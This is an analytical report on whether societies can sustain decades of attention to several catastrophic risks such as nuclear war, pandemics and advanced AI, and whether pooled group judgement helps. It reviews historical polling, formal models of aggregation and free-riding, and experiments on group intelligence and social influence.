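# Collective Intelligence and Sustained Attention to Several Long-Term Catastrophic Risks

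## The question and the terms it uses

Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and asteroid impact are very different dangers, but each could harm people across the world and will outlast the governments now in office. Researchers who study them ask whether societies and international institutions can sustain attention to several of them for decades, and whether better ways of pooling knowledge and judgement would help.

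The history of American concern about nuclear weapons shows the difficulty. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, "especially nuclear war", as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 percent did, and the item soon dropped off the list. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) dates the turn to September 1963, eleven months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the US Senate ratified a treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. The Student Peace Union's national conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates. In the spring of 1964 only twenty-five came, and the group disbanded.

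The weapons remained after the treaty, which allowed underground tests. The United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The world's stockpile grew from 33,977 warheads in 1963 to 55,246 in 1980, according to *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the stockpile peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

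Warhead counts are only part of the danger. Boyer grants that fear fell partly for a rational reason, because the thaw between the superpowers had made war less likely. But he also lists causes that had little to do with the risk itself. Treaties gave an appearance of progress even where they limited little. Underground tests produced no fallout scares and no pictures for television. Civilian nuclear power made the atom look cheerful, and strategy was left to a few specialists whom the public could not follow. Studio C Chicago also quotes him as saying that the Vietnam War and Watergate took over public attention.

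Concern did come back, and protest revived in many countries after 1980. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* gives an estimate of five million demonstrators in the autumn of 1983. The danger has also lasted. In January 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads, with 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

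### Kinds of risk

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *Global catastrophic risks*, define a global catastrophic risk as one with the potential to inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The definition is deliberately loose. It excludes a disaster that kills ten thousand people and includes one that kills ten million, even if some region escapes unharmed, but leaves the cases in between vague. Existential risks are the narrower class that could end humanity. The broader term suits this question better because few familiar dangers clearly belong to the narrower class. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental degradation could plausibly kill everyone, but holds that their likelihood and scale still justify prevention.

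A long-horizon risk is one whose harm may come decades after the decisions that cause or prevent it. Climate change is a clear example. Nuclear war fits the definition less well. Kristensen and Norris estimated in 2013 that about 1,800 warheads could be launched within 5 to 15 minutes of an order. However, the arsenals result from decisions made many years earlier.

Interlocking risks share causes or make one another more likely or more severe. Slow regulation is one shared cause. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’*, a United Nations University paper, Day (2024) counts AI and biotechnology among the fields that move faster than efforts to contain them. The same lag therefore raises the risk from both an uncontrolled AI system and an engineered pathogen. One risk can also worsen another. *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025), published in a regional journal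 of *The Lancet*, names climate change among the factors that keep the Asia–Pacific region at high risk of outbreaks.

### Intelligence, attention and what they leave out

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to combine what its members separately know, so that it solves problems or makes judgements better than its members could alone. A school of fish can follow a temperature gradient that no single fish can sense, because each fish adjusts its course to its neighbours. People use more explicit methods, such as aggregation, which means any rule that turns many judgements into one, like a median, a vote or a market price. A group can do better than its average member but worse than its best one, so the phrase "better than its members" needs care.

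Collective attention is how much of a society's or institution's limited time, coverage and agenda goes to an issue. Day calls its usual failure a "crisis-driven attention deficit disorder", in which governments rush from one emergency to the next.

Writers on the subject often treat attention, worry, a place on the agenda, and action as the same thing. Worry is how concerned people say they are, and it can persist after coverage ends. When the power failed across the American Northeast in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun, although magazines had largely dropped the subject by then. Boyer calls the evidence for such buried fear scattered, and one blackout cannot establish how common it was. The poll figures are ambiguous too. People asked to name the most urgent problem must rank their concerns, so the share naming nuclear war can fall because concern about Vietnam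 has risen, even if nobody worries less about nuclear war.

An issue is on the agenda when an institution has formally taken it up in a plan, a committee or a conference. Action means that someone then makes a change that affects the risk. In the years before Covid-19, pandemics stayed on the American policy agenda, but action fell far short. According to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, preparedness was a priority after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and report after report identified the gaps. In January 2017 the outgoing administration ran a pandemic exercise for its successor, which discarded much of the help on offer. The government did not replace the more than 85 million N95 respirators it had handed out during the influenza pandemic of 2009. Funding for global health security fell by half in 2019.

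Governments can also sign treaties when public attention is low. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit strategic arms in 1972, when the public no longer saw nuclear war as an urgent problem. But such treaties may not go far enough. By Boyer's account, the 1972 agreements limited missile launchers for five years and did not address the growing power and accuracy of the warheads, which he regards as the most volatile part of the arms race.

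### Group performance as infrastructure

Most work on catastrophic risk looks for ways to prevent one danger at a time. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Vicky Chuqiao Yang, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, propose to work on something that all the dangers have in common. They observe that the outcome of many, perhaps all, of these risks depends on how well groups of people perform. In a pandemic, individuals have to change their habits while scientists do research and states set policy, and a failure in any of these can undo the rest. Yang and Sandberg call a factor that helps against many risks "infrastructure", and they argue that collective intelligence is such a factor.

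They use a tightrope walker as a comparison. One could study every gust of wind that might bring her down, or one could give her a balancing pole. The pole does nothing about the wind, but it means that only a harder push will topple her, and it lets her correct her balance with small movements. They argue qualitatively and do not estimate how much risk better groups would remove.

Some independent work supports the idea that general protections exist. *No Place to Hide* reviews research on which places would best withstand nuclear war, asteroid strikes, large volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and other shocks. A few factors recur across the scenarios, including high governance quality, geographic isolation and self-sufficiency in food. The last two depend little on pooled judgement, and many of the factors conflict with one another. The review also deals more with surviving a catastrophe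 than with preventing one. It supports the general idea of infrastructure more than the claim that collective intelligence is the piece most worth building. Better ways of combining knowledge would also help weapons laboratories as much as anyone, so Yang and Sandberg's case depends on the gains going mostly to groups that prevent harm.

Scholars who study collective decisions about catastrophe usually treat them as coordination problems and use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the tragedy of the commons, each user of a shared pasture gains by grazing one more animal, until together they ruin the pasture. Yang and Sandberg accept that such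 models are informative but object to using them alone, for two reasons.

One reason is that the models typically have few players, or few types of player, and fixed explicit rules, whereas real societies contain many kinds of actor whose ways of dealing with one another are often unspoken and change over time. Chimpanzees cooperate flexibly in small groups, and ants cooperate in huge numbers with rigid roles. Only humans cooperate flexibly in huge numbers, and a model with fixed rules doesn't explain how. The other reason is that the coordination frame focuses on bad outcomes to avoid, and so neglects what a group can do that its members cannot. The second reason seems stronger. A commons already has many users, and game theorists can let rules change, so the first is a criticism of typical models more than of the method. But a theory of why cooperation fails doesn't explain what cooperating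 groups should do to judge well, which is the question Yang and Sandberg want to answer.

Yang and Sandberg see collective intelligence working by two routes, prediction and adaptation. Prediction begins with somebody noticing a danger, and they emphasize the role of committed minorities, small groups that hold to their view whatever others think. The geochemist Clair Patterson built up a network of people concerned about lead in the environment, and a few atmospheric scientists documented the loss of ozone, long before international bodies responded. Yang and Sandberg place today's asteroid watchers and AI safety researchers in the same position. Once a danger has been identified, groups can estimate its likelihood by aggregating their members' judgments. This is hard for catastrophes, which are unprecedented or have left very little data, and Yang and Sandberg think that detecting and responding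 to them quickly is often more feasible than forecasting when they will happen. As evidence they cite a contest to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team took under nine hours, with a scheme that paid people for recruiting good searchers as well as for finding balloons. The speed is striking, but the searchers knew exactly what they were looking for and that it existed.

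Adaptation follows the first warning. People have to invent many different responses and test them quickly, and the good ones have to spread faster than the hazard changes. Yang and Sandberg think decentralised groups have a clear advantage here over central control, which tends to be slow and poorly informed. They stress shared data, such as the figures Our World in Data supplied to agencies during Covid-19, and collective memory, such as the stones in Japanese villages that carry warnings of past tsunamis. But they concede that top-down control may be better where timescales are long, and where a severe catastrophe has to be avoided at all costs. On that reading, their argument is strongest for the hours and months of a crisis and weaker for the decades of prevention before it.

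Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that most studies of collective intelligence concern routine tasks such as brainstorming or medical diagnosis, and that nobody yet knows whether the conditions that help a team with those tasks also help with urgent, high-stakes decisions that affect a vast population. The research also provides no recipe for building a good group. Duration is another gap, since a team that diagnoses skin cancer well has not had to keep a subject in mind for thirty years.

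### The objection from conflicting interests

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still think that it misses the main problem. On this view, catastrophic risks persist because the parties want different things, and better information does not change what they want. On climate policy, for example, Day points out that after forty years of rigorous findings, the 2023 United Nations climate conference, COP28, still reached no consensus on phasing out fossil fuels. He blames vested interests and the free-rider problem, in which a country has little reason to pay for a benefit that its citizens will share with everyone else. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer example. Every government that has them knows what they do, yet all nine continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025, according to SIPRI. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and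 in May the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty closed without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

Yang and Sandberg answer that differences between people can be a resource. Each fish in a school senses the food, temperature and predators in its own patch of water and prefers its own direction. Because every fish also responds to its neighbours, the school reacts to a far wider environment than any one fish perceives. Yang and Sandberg argue that, with the right aggregation rule, individuals who act on different information and want different outcomes can still produce an intelligent result.

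The reply works for one sort of disagreement. Fish prefer different directions largely because they have sensed different things, and they all gain from staying in the school. People who disagree for similar reasons should move closer when they pool what they know. The test is whether they would still disagree if each knew everything the others know. An oil exporter and a low-lying island might well still disagree, and two rival nuclear powers could know each other's exact warhead counts and both go on building. Yang and Sandberg define the task as processing information "to reach common goals", but the sceptic doubts that the parties have a common goal.

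Still, interest and information are hard to separate in practice. Kristensen and Norris blame secrecy about arsenals for mistrust and misunderstanding between states, and better information could remove that part of a conflict. Yang and Sandberg also cite a better example than the fish, Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that manage shared resources without central control, where users compete for the same water or pasture. They suggest treating safety as such a resource, though they admit that doing so worldwide would be a challenge. The objection therefore narrows the proposal but doesn't defeat it. Pooled judgement can show parties what they have in common and where their fears are mistaken, but settling the remaining conflicts takes bargaining, money or law.

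### Four tests

Evidence on whether societies can sustain attention to these risks comes from laboratory studies, polls, archives, elections and the records of international bodies. This report uses four tests to compare these kinds of evidence.

The question is whether attention to a risk lasts after the initial shock of a disaster. A surge of concern in the following weeks is easy to find but is weak evidence of lasting attention. Measuring concern after news coverage has faded is more informative.

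Does the attention cover several risks at once? An institution can monitor asteroids well and have no view on pandemics, and a public that starts attending to climate change may or may not stop attending to nuclear war.

Does attention last for decades? It may survive the first few years after a shock but end with the generation that remembers the shock, which can be too soon for a long-term risk.

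Evidence that attention leads to action has to be a concrete act, such as refilling a stockpile, dismantling a warhead or enforcing a rule against someone who would rather ignore it. A signed treaty is weaker evidence, because after the 1963 test ban the United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground, and the world's arsenals were far larger twenty years later.

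## Formal models of group judgement and of limited attention

Formal models set out the conditions under which pooling judgements helps, attention lapses, or states leave a danger for one another to deal with. They cannot show whether real governments will watch several risks for decades, but we can ask whether world politics meets those conditions. The simplest models concern accuracy.

### When an average beats its members

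Suppose three analysts estimate a quantity whose true value is 25, and their estimates are 10, 20 and 60. The average is 30, which misses by 5. Statisticians usually square errors so that misses above and below the truth don't cancel out and large misses count heavily. The group's squared error is 25. The analysts' squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. The spread of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from 30, is 466.7. Subtracting the spread from the analysts' average squared error gives 491.7 − 466.7 = 25, the group's squared error.

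This works for any set of numbers. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from that person's estimate to the group average and the distance from the group average to the truth. Squaring their sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. Averaged over the group, the cross term vanishes, because the distances from an average always add up to zero. What remains, rearranged, is

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

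where diversity means only the spread of the estimates. The social scientist Scott Page has popularised this identity as the Diversity Prediction Theorem.

The spread can't be negative, so the group's squared error is never greater than the average squared error of its members. The group may well fail to beat its best member, though. The analyst who guessed 20 also missed by 5, tying with the group. Adding diversity doesn't always help either. If the third analyst had said 90 instead of 60, diversity would have risen from 466.7 to 1,266.7, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 491.7 to 1,491.7, and the group would have missed by 15. Romaniega (2023) makes a similar point in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stressing that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity.

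In world politics, the weakest assumption is that participants honestly estimate one agreed quantity. The identity holds for dishonest numbers too, so if a government exaggerates a threat to win money or concessions, the exaggeration counts as diversity. Nobody will ever learn the true probability of a nuclear war this century, so nobody can calculate how accurate a pooled estimate of it was. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers will soon be known.

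### Majorities and shared errors

Many groups decide by voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority is right when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every voter has the same chance of picking it. If 11 voters are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

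By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right only 40 percent of the time. A majority vote among 11 of them is right about 25 percent of the time, and among 101 only about 2 percent. More voters help only if each is better than a coin toss, and for an unprecedented danger, nobody has a track record that shows whether they are.

The assumption least likely to hold, however, is independence. Governments read the same few scientific assessments, share intelligence with allies and copy their neighbours. The effect is easiest to see with averages. Let each person's error have variance s², which is its average squared size, and let the errors of any two people have correlation r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the average of n people combines n individual variances with n(n − 1) shared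 terms, each worth rs², and divides the total by n²:

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the group grows.

| People averaged | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s² | s² |
| 10 | 0.10 s² | 0.37 s² |
| 100 | 0.01 s² | 0.307 s² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 s² |

With r = 0.3, a hundred people do little better than ten. They are about as accurate as three independent people, and no crowd can do better than the equivalent of three and a third. Finding people who make different mistakes is therefore better than enlarging a panel of similar ones. Yang and Sandberg note that conformity and ordinary market rewards work against this. They cite a proposal by Mann and Helbing to reward minorities for accurate predictions, especially when the majority is wrong. For a harm that may come in fifty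 years, though, the reward would arrive too late to motivate anyone. Some of the experiments on social influence suggest that discussion can also make people's errors more alike.

Even this formula can overstate a group's accuracy, because it measures only how much the members' errors vary. If everyone's estimate is biased in the same direction, the average is too, and adding people doesn't correct it. In world politics, the most doubtful assumption is that analysts have no shared bias. Today's analysts all trained in a world that has never had a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. That shared history may well lower all their estimates, and comparing the estimates with one another would not reveal it.

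### Diverse problem solvers and able ones

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page made the stronger claim that a randomly chosen group could outperform a group of the best individuals when members search for a solution by building on one another's progress. They summarised this as "diversity trumps ability".

Romaniega illustrates the idea with a small example. There are four options, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. A problem solver is a rule that starts from one option and either stays there or moves to a better one. The first solver moves from a to b and from c to d, but is stuck at b. The second can only move from b to c, and the third only from a to b. Averaged over the four starting points, the first solver scores 3/4 and the others 11/16 each. A group made up of copies of the first solver gets stuck at b if it starts from a or b, but the three different solvers, taking turns, can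 reach d from any start.

Hong and Page's general theorem requires several conditions. All solvers must value the options identically, and none may move to a worse option. Every solver must fail to reach the best option from some starting points, but for every option except the best, at least one solver must be able to find a better one. One solver must be the best on average. The groups must come from an unlimited supply of copies of the solvers, and extra copies of the same solver must add nothing.

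The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that these conditions already contain the conclusion. She takes six solvers and picks a group of fifty by rolling a die, with copies allowed. The group almost certainly includes all six, who together always find the best option. She then rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the best fifty, which are almost certainly all copies of the single best solver. This group sometimes fails because, by assumption, the best solver sometimes does. The random group wins because it contains everyone, including the best solver. The result doesn't help an employer choose between real applicants, who do not come in identical copies.

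Thompson also found an error in the theorem as Hong and Page stated it. If two options have equal value, solvers can move back and forth between them without making progress, and the theorem can then be false. Requiring all the values to differ repairs it, but she holds that the repaired theorem has "no mathematical interest and little content".

Romaniega takes the criticism further by showing that, on the same assumptions, a large enough random group always reaches the right answer unanimously, which is a good reason to doubt the assumptions. If copies of an able solver could divide the work, as able people do, the guarantee would disappear. He also proves a theorem, on different assumptions, in which ability trumps diversity. This reversal suggests that we can learn little about real committees from either theorem.

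However, he is wrong to object that a group without the first solver could not outperform it in the example above. By his own figures, the second and third solvers together reach c from a, b or c, and stay at d if they start there. Their average is 13/16, which is higher than the best solver's 3/4. So two weaker solvers can outperform a stronger one without its help, though this isn't guaranteed.

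Hong and Page also ran a simulation, for which Thompson's criticism is less conclusive. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a value. Each solver had a list of three step sizes between 1 and 20 and moved forward by one of these steps whenever that led to a higher value. A group of ten solvers picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better than a group of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but argued that randomness caused it. Groups she built to have the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

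Daniel Kuehn in 2017 and Daniel Singer in 2019 published replies. Singer defended diversity as the explanation and asked for more care in measuring it, and Thompson's own data support him. Hong and Page's measure compares lists position by position, so the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. In the run that Thompson prints, the ten best solvers have only ten different step sizes, while the ten random solvers have nineteen of the possible twenty. A group gets stuck only where none of its steps leads upward, so the random group has fewer places to get stuck. A group can get the highest possible diversity score with just ten step sizes, which may be why Thompson's specially built groups disappointed. In the simulation, it helps a group to cover more of the possible step sizes, and random selection happens to do that well.

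Yang and Sandberg cite Hong and Page for the finding that diverse non-experts can outperform a homogeneous group of experts. This goes further than Hong and Page's theorem and simulation, neither of which includes experts, though Yang and Sandberg also cite other work on the benefits of diversity. Hong and Page's assumption that all solvers value the options identically is the one least likely to hold in world politics. One nuclear power may count a new missile defence as an improvement while its rival counts it as a loss. When they take turns, each may undo the other's changes.

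### Attention at the top and below it

A group that could judge a risk accurately must still give it attention. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that plentiful information makes attention scarce. *On Online Attention Dynamics* (Castaldo, Frasca and Venturini, 2022) reviews what happens when online items compete for attention. Cha and colleagues found in 2009 that the most popular 10 percent of YouTube videos drew nearly 80 percent of the views. One reason is that people notice what others have noticed. In a simple model borrowed from epidemiology, the rate at which people hear of something is proportional to the share who already know of it multiplied by the share who don't. Attention then grows slowly, speeds up, and levels off when few people are left to tell. An early lead matters a great deal in this process, so the attention a danger receives need not match its size.

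Unlike online audiences, governments can pay people to watch dull subjects. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner built their account of American government on a division of labour between leaders and specialised bodies. Presidents, cabinets and legislative leaders have limited time, so they process issues serially, taking up one or a few at a time. Agencies and committees process issues in parallel, so one can deal with aviation while another deals with drug safety.

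Most issues stay in the specialised bodies most of the time. The same officials apply the same understanding of the problem from year to year, and each budget starts from the last one, so policy changes in small steps. Meanwhile, signs that the policy no longer fits may accumulate. Leaders who are busy elsewhere respond too little, or not at all, until an accident or a campaign forces them to take up the issue. New people then redefine the problem, and the policy undergoes years of postponed adjustment at once. Afterwards the leaders turn to something else, and the specialised bodies carry on under the new policy.

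For evidence, Jones and Baumgartner studied annual changes in American federal spending since the Second World War. They reasoned that if government adjusted in proportion to many separate signals, the changes would form a bell curve. They found many more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve would contain, and fewer moderate ones. The pattern fits their account but does not prove it, since legislative rules that block most changes until a large majority forms could produce something similar. The study also measured only spending, and a jump in spending on a danger need not reduce the danger.

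This account implies that leaders are poorly placed to monitor several catastrophic risks at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a head of government can take up four of forty large issues each year. If the issues took equal turns, each would come up once every ten years. In practice, urgent issues displace distant ones, so a risk with no deadline may wait much longer. The risks therefore have to be monitored in parallel, by bodies whose staff keep working when nobody else is interested.

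But parallel bodies can rarely make a large change without the leaders, so they need a way to alert them. If leaders respond to every alarm, they will waste effort on false ones and may stop listening, and if they respond only to very strong ones, they may respond too late. Specialised bodies also tend to neglect risks that interlock. Jonathan Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, traces the habit of treating one risk at a time to agencies with a single mission, narrow legal powers and separate fields of expertise. In 1995, he and John Graham had proposed a council of risk analysts that would look for future risks and settle trade-offs between agencies. Such a council would also need some of the leaders' attention to have any effect.

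The assumption that there is a top level of leadership fits world politics worst. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a chapter that first appeared in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) found separate clusters of treaties and bodies for each hazard, with differing memberships and mandates, and no central body with the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or to foresee them. The world therefore has parallel processing but no leader to whom an issue can rise. An abrupt change of global policy requires many national leaders, each with a different queue of issues, to take up the same one at about the same time. Parallel processing also strains small states. Rhodes and Kemp point out that as forums multiply, poorer governments struggle to take part in all of them.

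### Why states leave prevention to one another

Governments that judge a risk correctly and attend to it may still decline to pay for protection. Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that one country's benefit leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude countries that did not contribute. This creates the free-rider problem already seen in climate policy.

A rough calculation illustrates how strong the temptation is to leave the spending to others. Wiener's 2005 review of *Catastrophe*, a book by the American judge Richard Posner, reports Posner's estimate that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. This counts 12 billion lives, half of them not yet born, at $50,000 each, whereas American regulators at the time valued a life at about $7 million. If some danger has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction in a given year, the expected loss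 is $600 million a year. A programme that removed the danger for $100 million a year would return six dollars to the world for every dollar spent. But if a hundred equal countries shared the benefit, a country would get back only six cents for each dollar it spent. Each could correctly conclude that it should not pay, and if they all did, the programme would not exist.

The result changes if countries are unequal. A country with a fifth of the total benefit would get back $1.20 for each dollar it spent and would find the programme worth funding alone. This may partly explain why asteroid detection has gone comparatively well. Rhodes and Kemp find that national space agencies and research institutions do most of the work and that projects funded by NASA, the American space agency, are particularly important. They also worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. A single rich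 country can search the sky for everyone, but it can't prevent pandemics alone, because an outbreak can start in whichever country monitors disease least.

The least realistic assumption in the simple public-good model is that each state chooses alone and only once. States deal with one another for decades and can make their own efforts depend on what others do. Wiener's review gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action implied that such goods would not be provided. Wiener allows that the theory might survive if the treaty served special interests. Repeated dealings do not guarantee cooperation, however. Rhodes and Kemp conclude that international law on nuclear weapons and climate change usually lacks clear means of enforcement and has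 largely failed to solve the collective action problem.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener thinks that rare, extreme risks, such as an asteroid strike or an engineered pathogen, also pose a problem because they may give no warning before the disaster. In a tragedy of the commons, the harm builds up gradually. In a fishery, for example, fish become scarcer and prices rise, so users have time to notice and devise rules, as many communities have done. Wiener calls the neglect of rare, extreme risks the "tragedy of the uncommons".

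Jonathan Wiener attributes the neglect of rare catastrophic risks to psychology and politics. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture he gave, lists three mechanisms. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an event that has not happened in living memory. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. Mass numbing is the tendency for concern to fade as the number of victims grows, so that one identified child may move people more than a billion statistical deaths. Underdeterrence means that the threat of punishment does too little to restrain those who create the risk. Lawsuits and lost elections come after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could leave nobody to sue or vote.

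Wiener argues that risks of catastrophes that would end a society have the strongest claim to precautions, because the society couldn't learn from them afterward. Uncertainty alone wouldn't set these risks apart, since many ordinary risks are uncertain too. He adds that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

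Wiener's argument and the public-good argument imply different remedies. A single world government would have nobody to free-ride on, but its citizens could still ignore a danger they had never experienced. Conversely, perfectly informed states might each still wait for the others to pay. Better pooling of knowledge could reduce the neglect Wiener describes, especially as he expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, but it would do much less to reduce free-riding.

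However, Wiener's review cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others, who found that people sometimes overstate rare and dreaded risks and neglect routine ones. Nuclear war, for example, worried Americans in 1959 although no two states had ever exchanged nuclear strikes.

The least likely assumption in Wiener's argument, when it is applied to catastrophic risks in general, is that there is nothing to learn from. People can learn from nuclear crises that came close to war, and Wiener himself recommends learning from near misses. Pandemics recur, and the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions, fell below Posner's threshold for a true catastrophe. Inexperience can't explain why the United States let its preparedness decline soon after Ebola. The crowded agendas that Jones and Baumgartner describe explain it better. Wiener's argument fits asteroid impact and the most extreme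 outcomes of advanced AI more closely, because the first full-scale experience of either could also be the last.

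## Experiments on how groups reason, deliberate and influence each other

Experimenters can observe how people respond to one another, which formal models have to assume, and can change one condition at a time. But their groups have usually been small and temporary, and most of the tasks had right answers, so the experiments provide more evidence about accuracy than about attention that has to last for decades.

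### Whether groups have a general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman documented in 1904. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether the same is true of groups. They assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

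Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. Woolley and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden scores that could account for such correlations. One factor explained 43 percent of the variation between groups, and the next explained 18 percent. A group's score on the first factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The average intelligence of its members correlated with that result at 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero with so few groups.

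A second study, of 152 groups of two to five members, gave similar figures of 44 and 20 percent. Its final task was an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did this task alone, the more intelligent ones did better, but the average intelligence of a group's members again made no significant difference to how well the group did.

The 43 percent is less impressive than it looks. If every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor explains this share of the variation:

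[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28 between them, the first factor's share of the variance is 42 percent, almost exactly what the first study found. The share would be 20 percent even if the five tasks were completely unrelated, so the large figure mostly reflects a modest correlation. At that correlation, a group's result on one task accounts for only about 8 percent (0.28 squared) of the variation in its results on another.

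Woolley and colleagues also found that groups scored higher on the factor when their members did well on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes (r = 0.26), and lower when a few people did most of the talking (r = −0.41, among the groups that wore devices to record their speech). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the factor. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many people score near the maximum on the eyes test, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

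Other researchers have had trouble finding the factor. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies with 19 independent samples. All attempts to reproduce the factor succeeded in the 12 samples that Woolley or her collaborators worked on, and all failed partly or completely in the 7 collected by independent researchers. Rowe and colleagues also pooled eight samples that tested whether the factor predicts performance on a separate task. The correlation was 0.26, half that found with the checkers game. They estimate that around 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

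The factor may just reflect members' individual intelligence. Bates and Gupta concluded from their own studies that members' average IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. The pooled evidence is mixed. In the five samples that Rowe and colleagues could use, average IQ had almost no correlation with later performance (0.06), but three earlier reviews of group performance in general had found a correlation of 0.28.

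The method may also produce a first factor whether or not that factor means anything. Barlow and Dennis gave 86 groups three tasks and found a first factor that explained 42 percent of the variation, much like the original study. But three unrelated tasks would give 33 percent by the formula above, and the factor's correlation with a later task was only 0.07.

The strongest evidence for a general factor comes from Woolley's own collaborators. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for the factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test set. How well members worked together predicted the factor best, followed by individual skill and then the make-up of the group. But the complaint that only one team finds the factor still stands. Rowe, Hattie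 and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies were the team's own and only about half had been published. Their own test, with 85 Australian students in 29 groups, favoured two factors over one, though 29 groups are too few to settle the question.

It is plausible that groups differ slightly in general ability, and that the difference depends on the tasks. Rowe and colleagues cite a review by Graf-Drasch and others, who concluded that a single factor fits only well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles. They found several separate abilities in tasks that involve planning, conflict and mixed motives. Arms control and pandemic preparation involve all three, so a test of general group ability would be a poor way to choose a committee to deal with them.

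### Seeing other people's answers

Groups can also pool their judgements without meeting. In the Delphi method, people make anonymous estimates, see feedback from the previous round and estimate again. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) reviews earlier research, which found that such feedback improves accuracy.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, six questions about Swiss geography, immigration and crime. The students estimated each answer five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and no information about the others' estimates for the rest.

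The group's error fell slightly in this experiment, although writers often cite the experiment as proof that social influence makes crowds less accurate. However, the estimates moved much closer together without moving much closer to the truth, so the true answer tended to end up near the edge of their range. The students also became more confident. Because the spread shrank while the group's error barely changed, the error identity implies that the average student became more accurate, and a reanalysis by Farrell confirmed this. The students therefore gained from seeing one another's answers, but a government that asked them for advice would be worse off, because it might mistake their close agreement for reliability.

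The rule for combining the estimates mattered more than the exchange. Switzerland's true population density was 184 people per square kilometre. The students' median first guess was 130, but their average was 2,644 because a few guessed very high. Across all the questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3 percent of cases. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, was closer in 77.1 percent. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can also differ by factors of a thousand, so if a panel reports only the average, that figure may mostly reflect its most extreme member's estimate.

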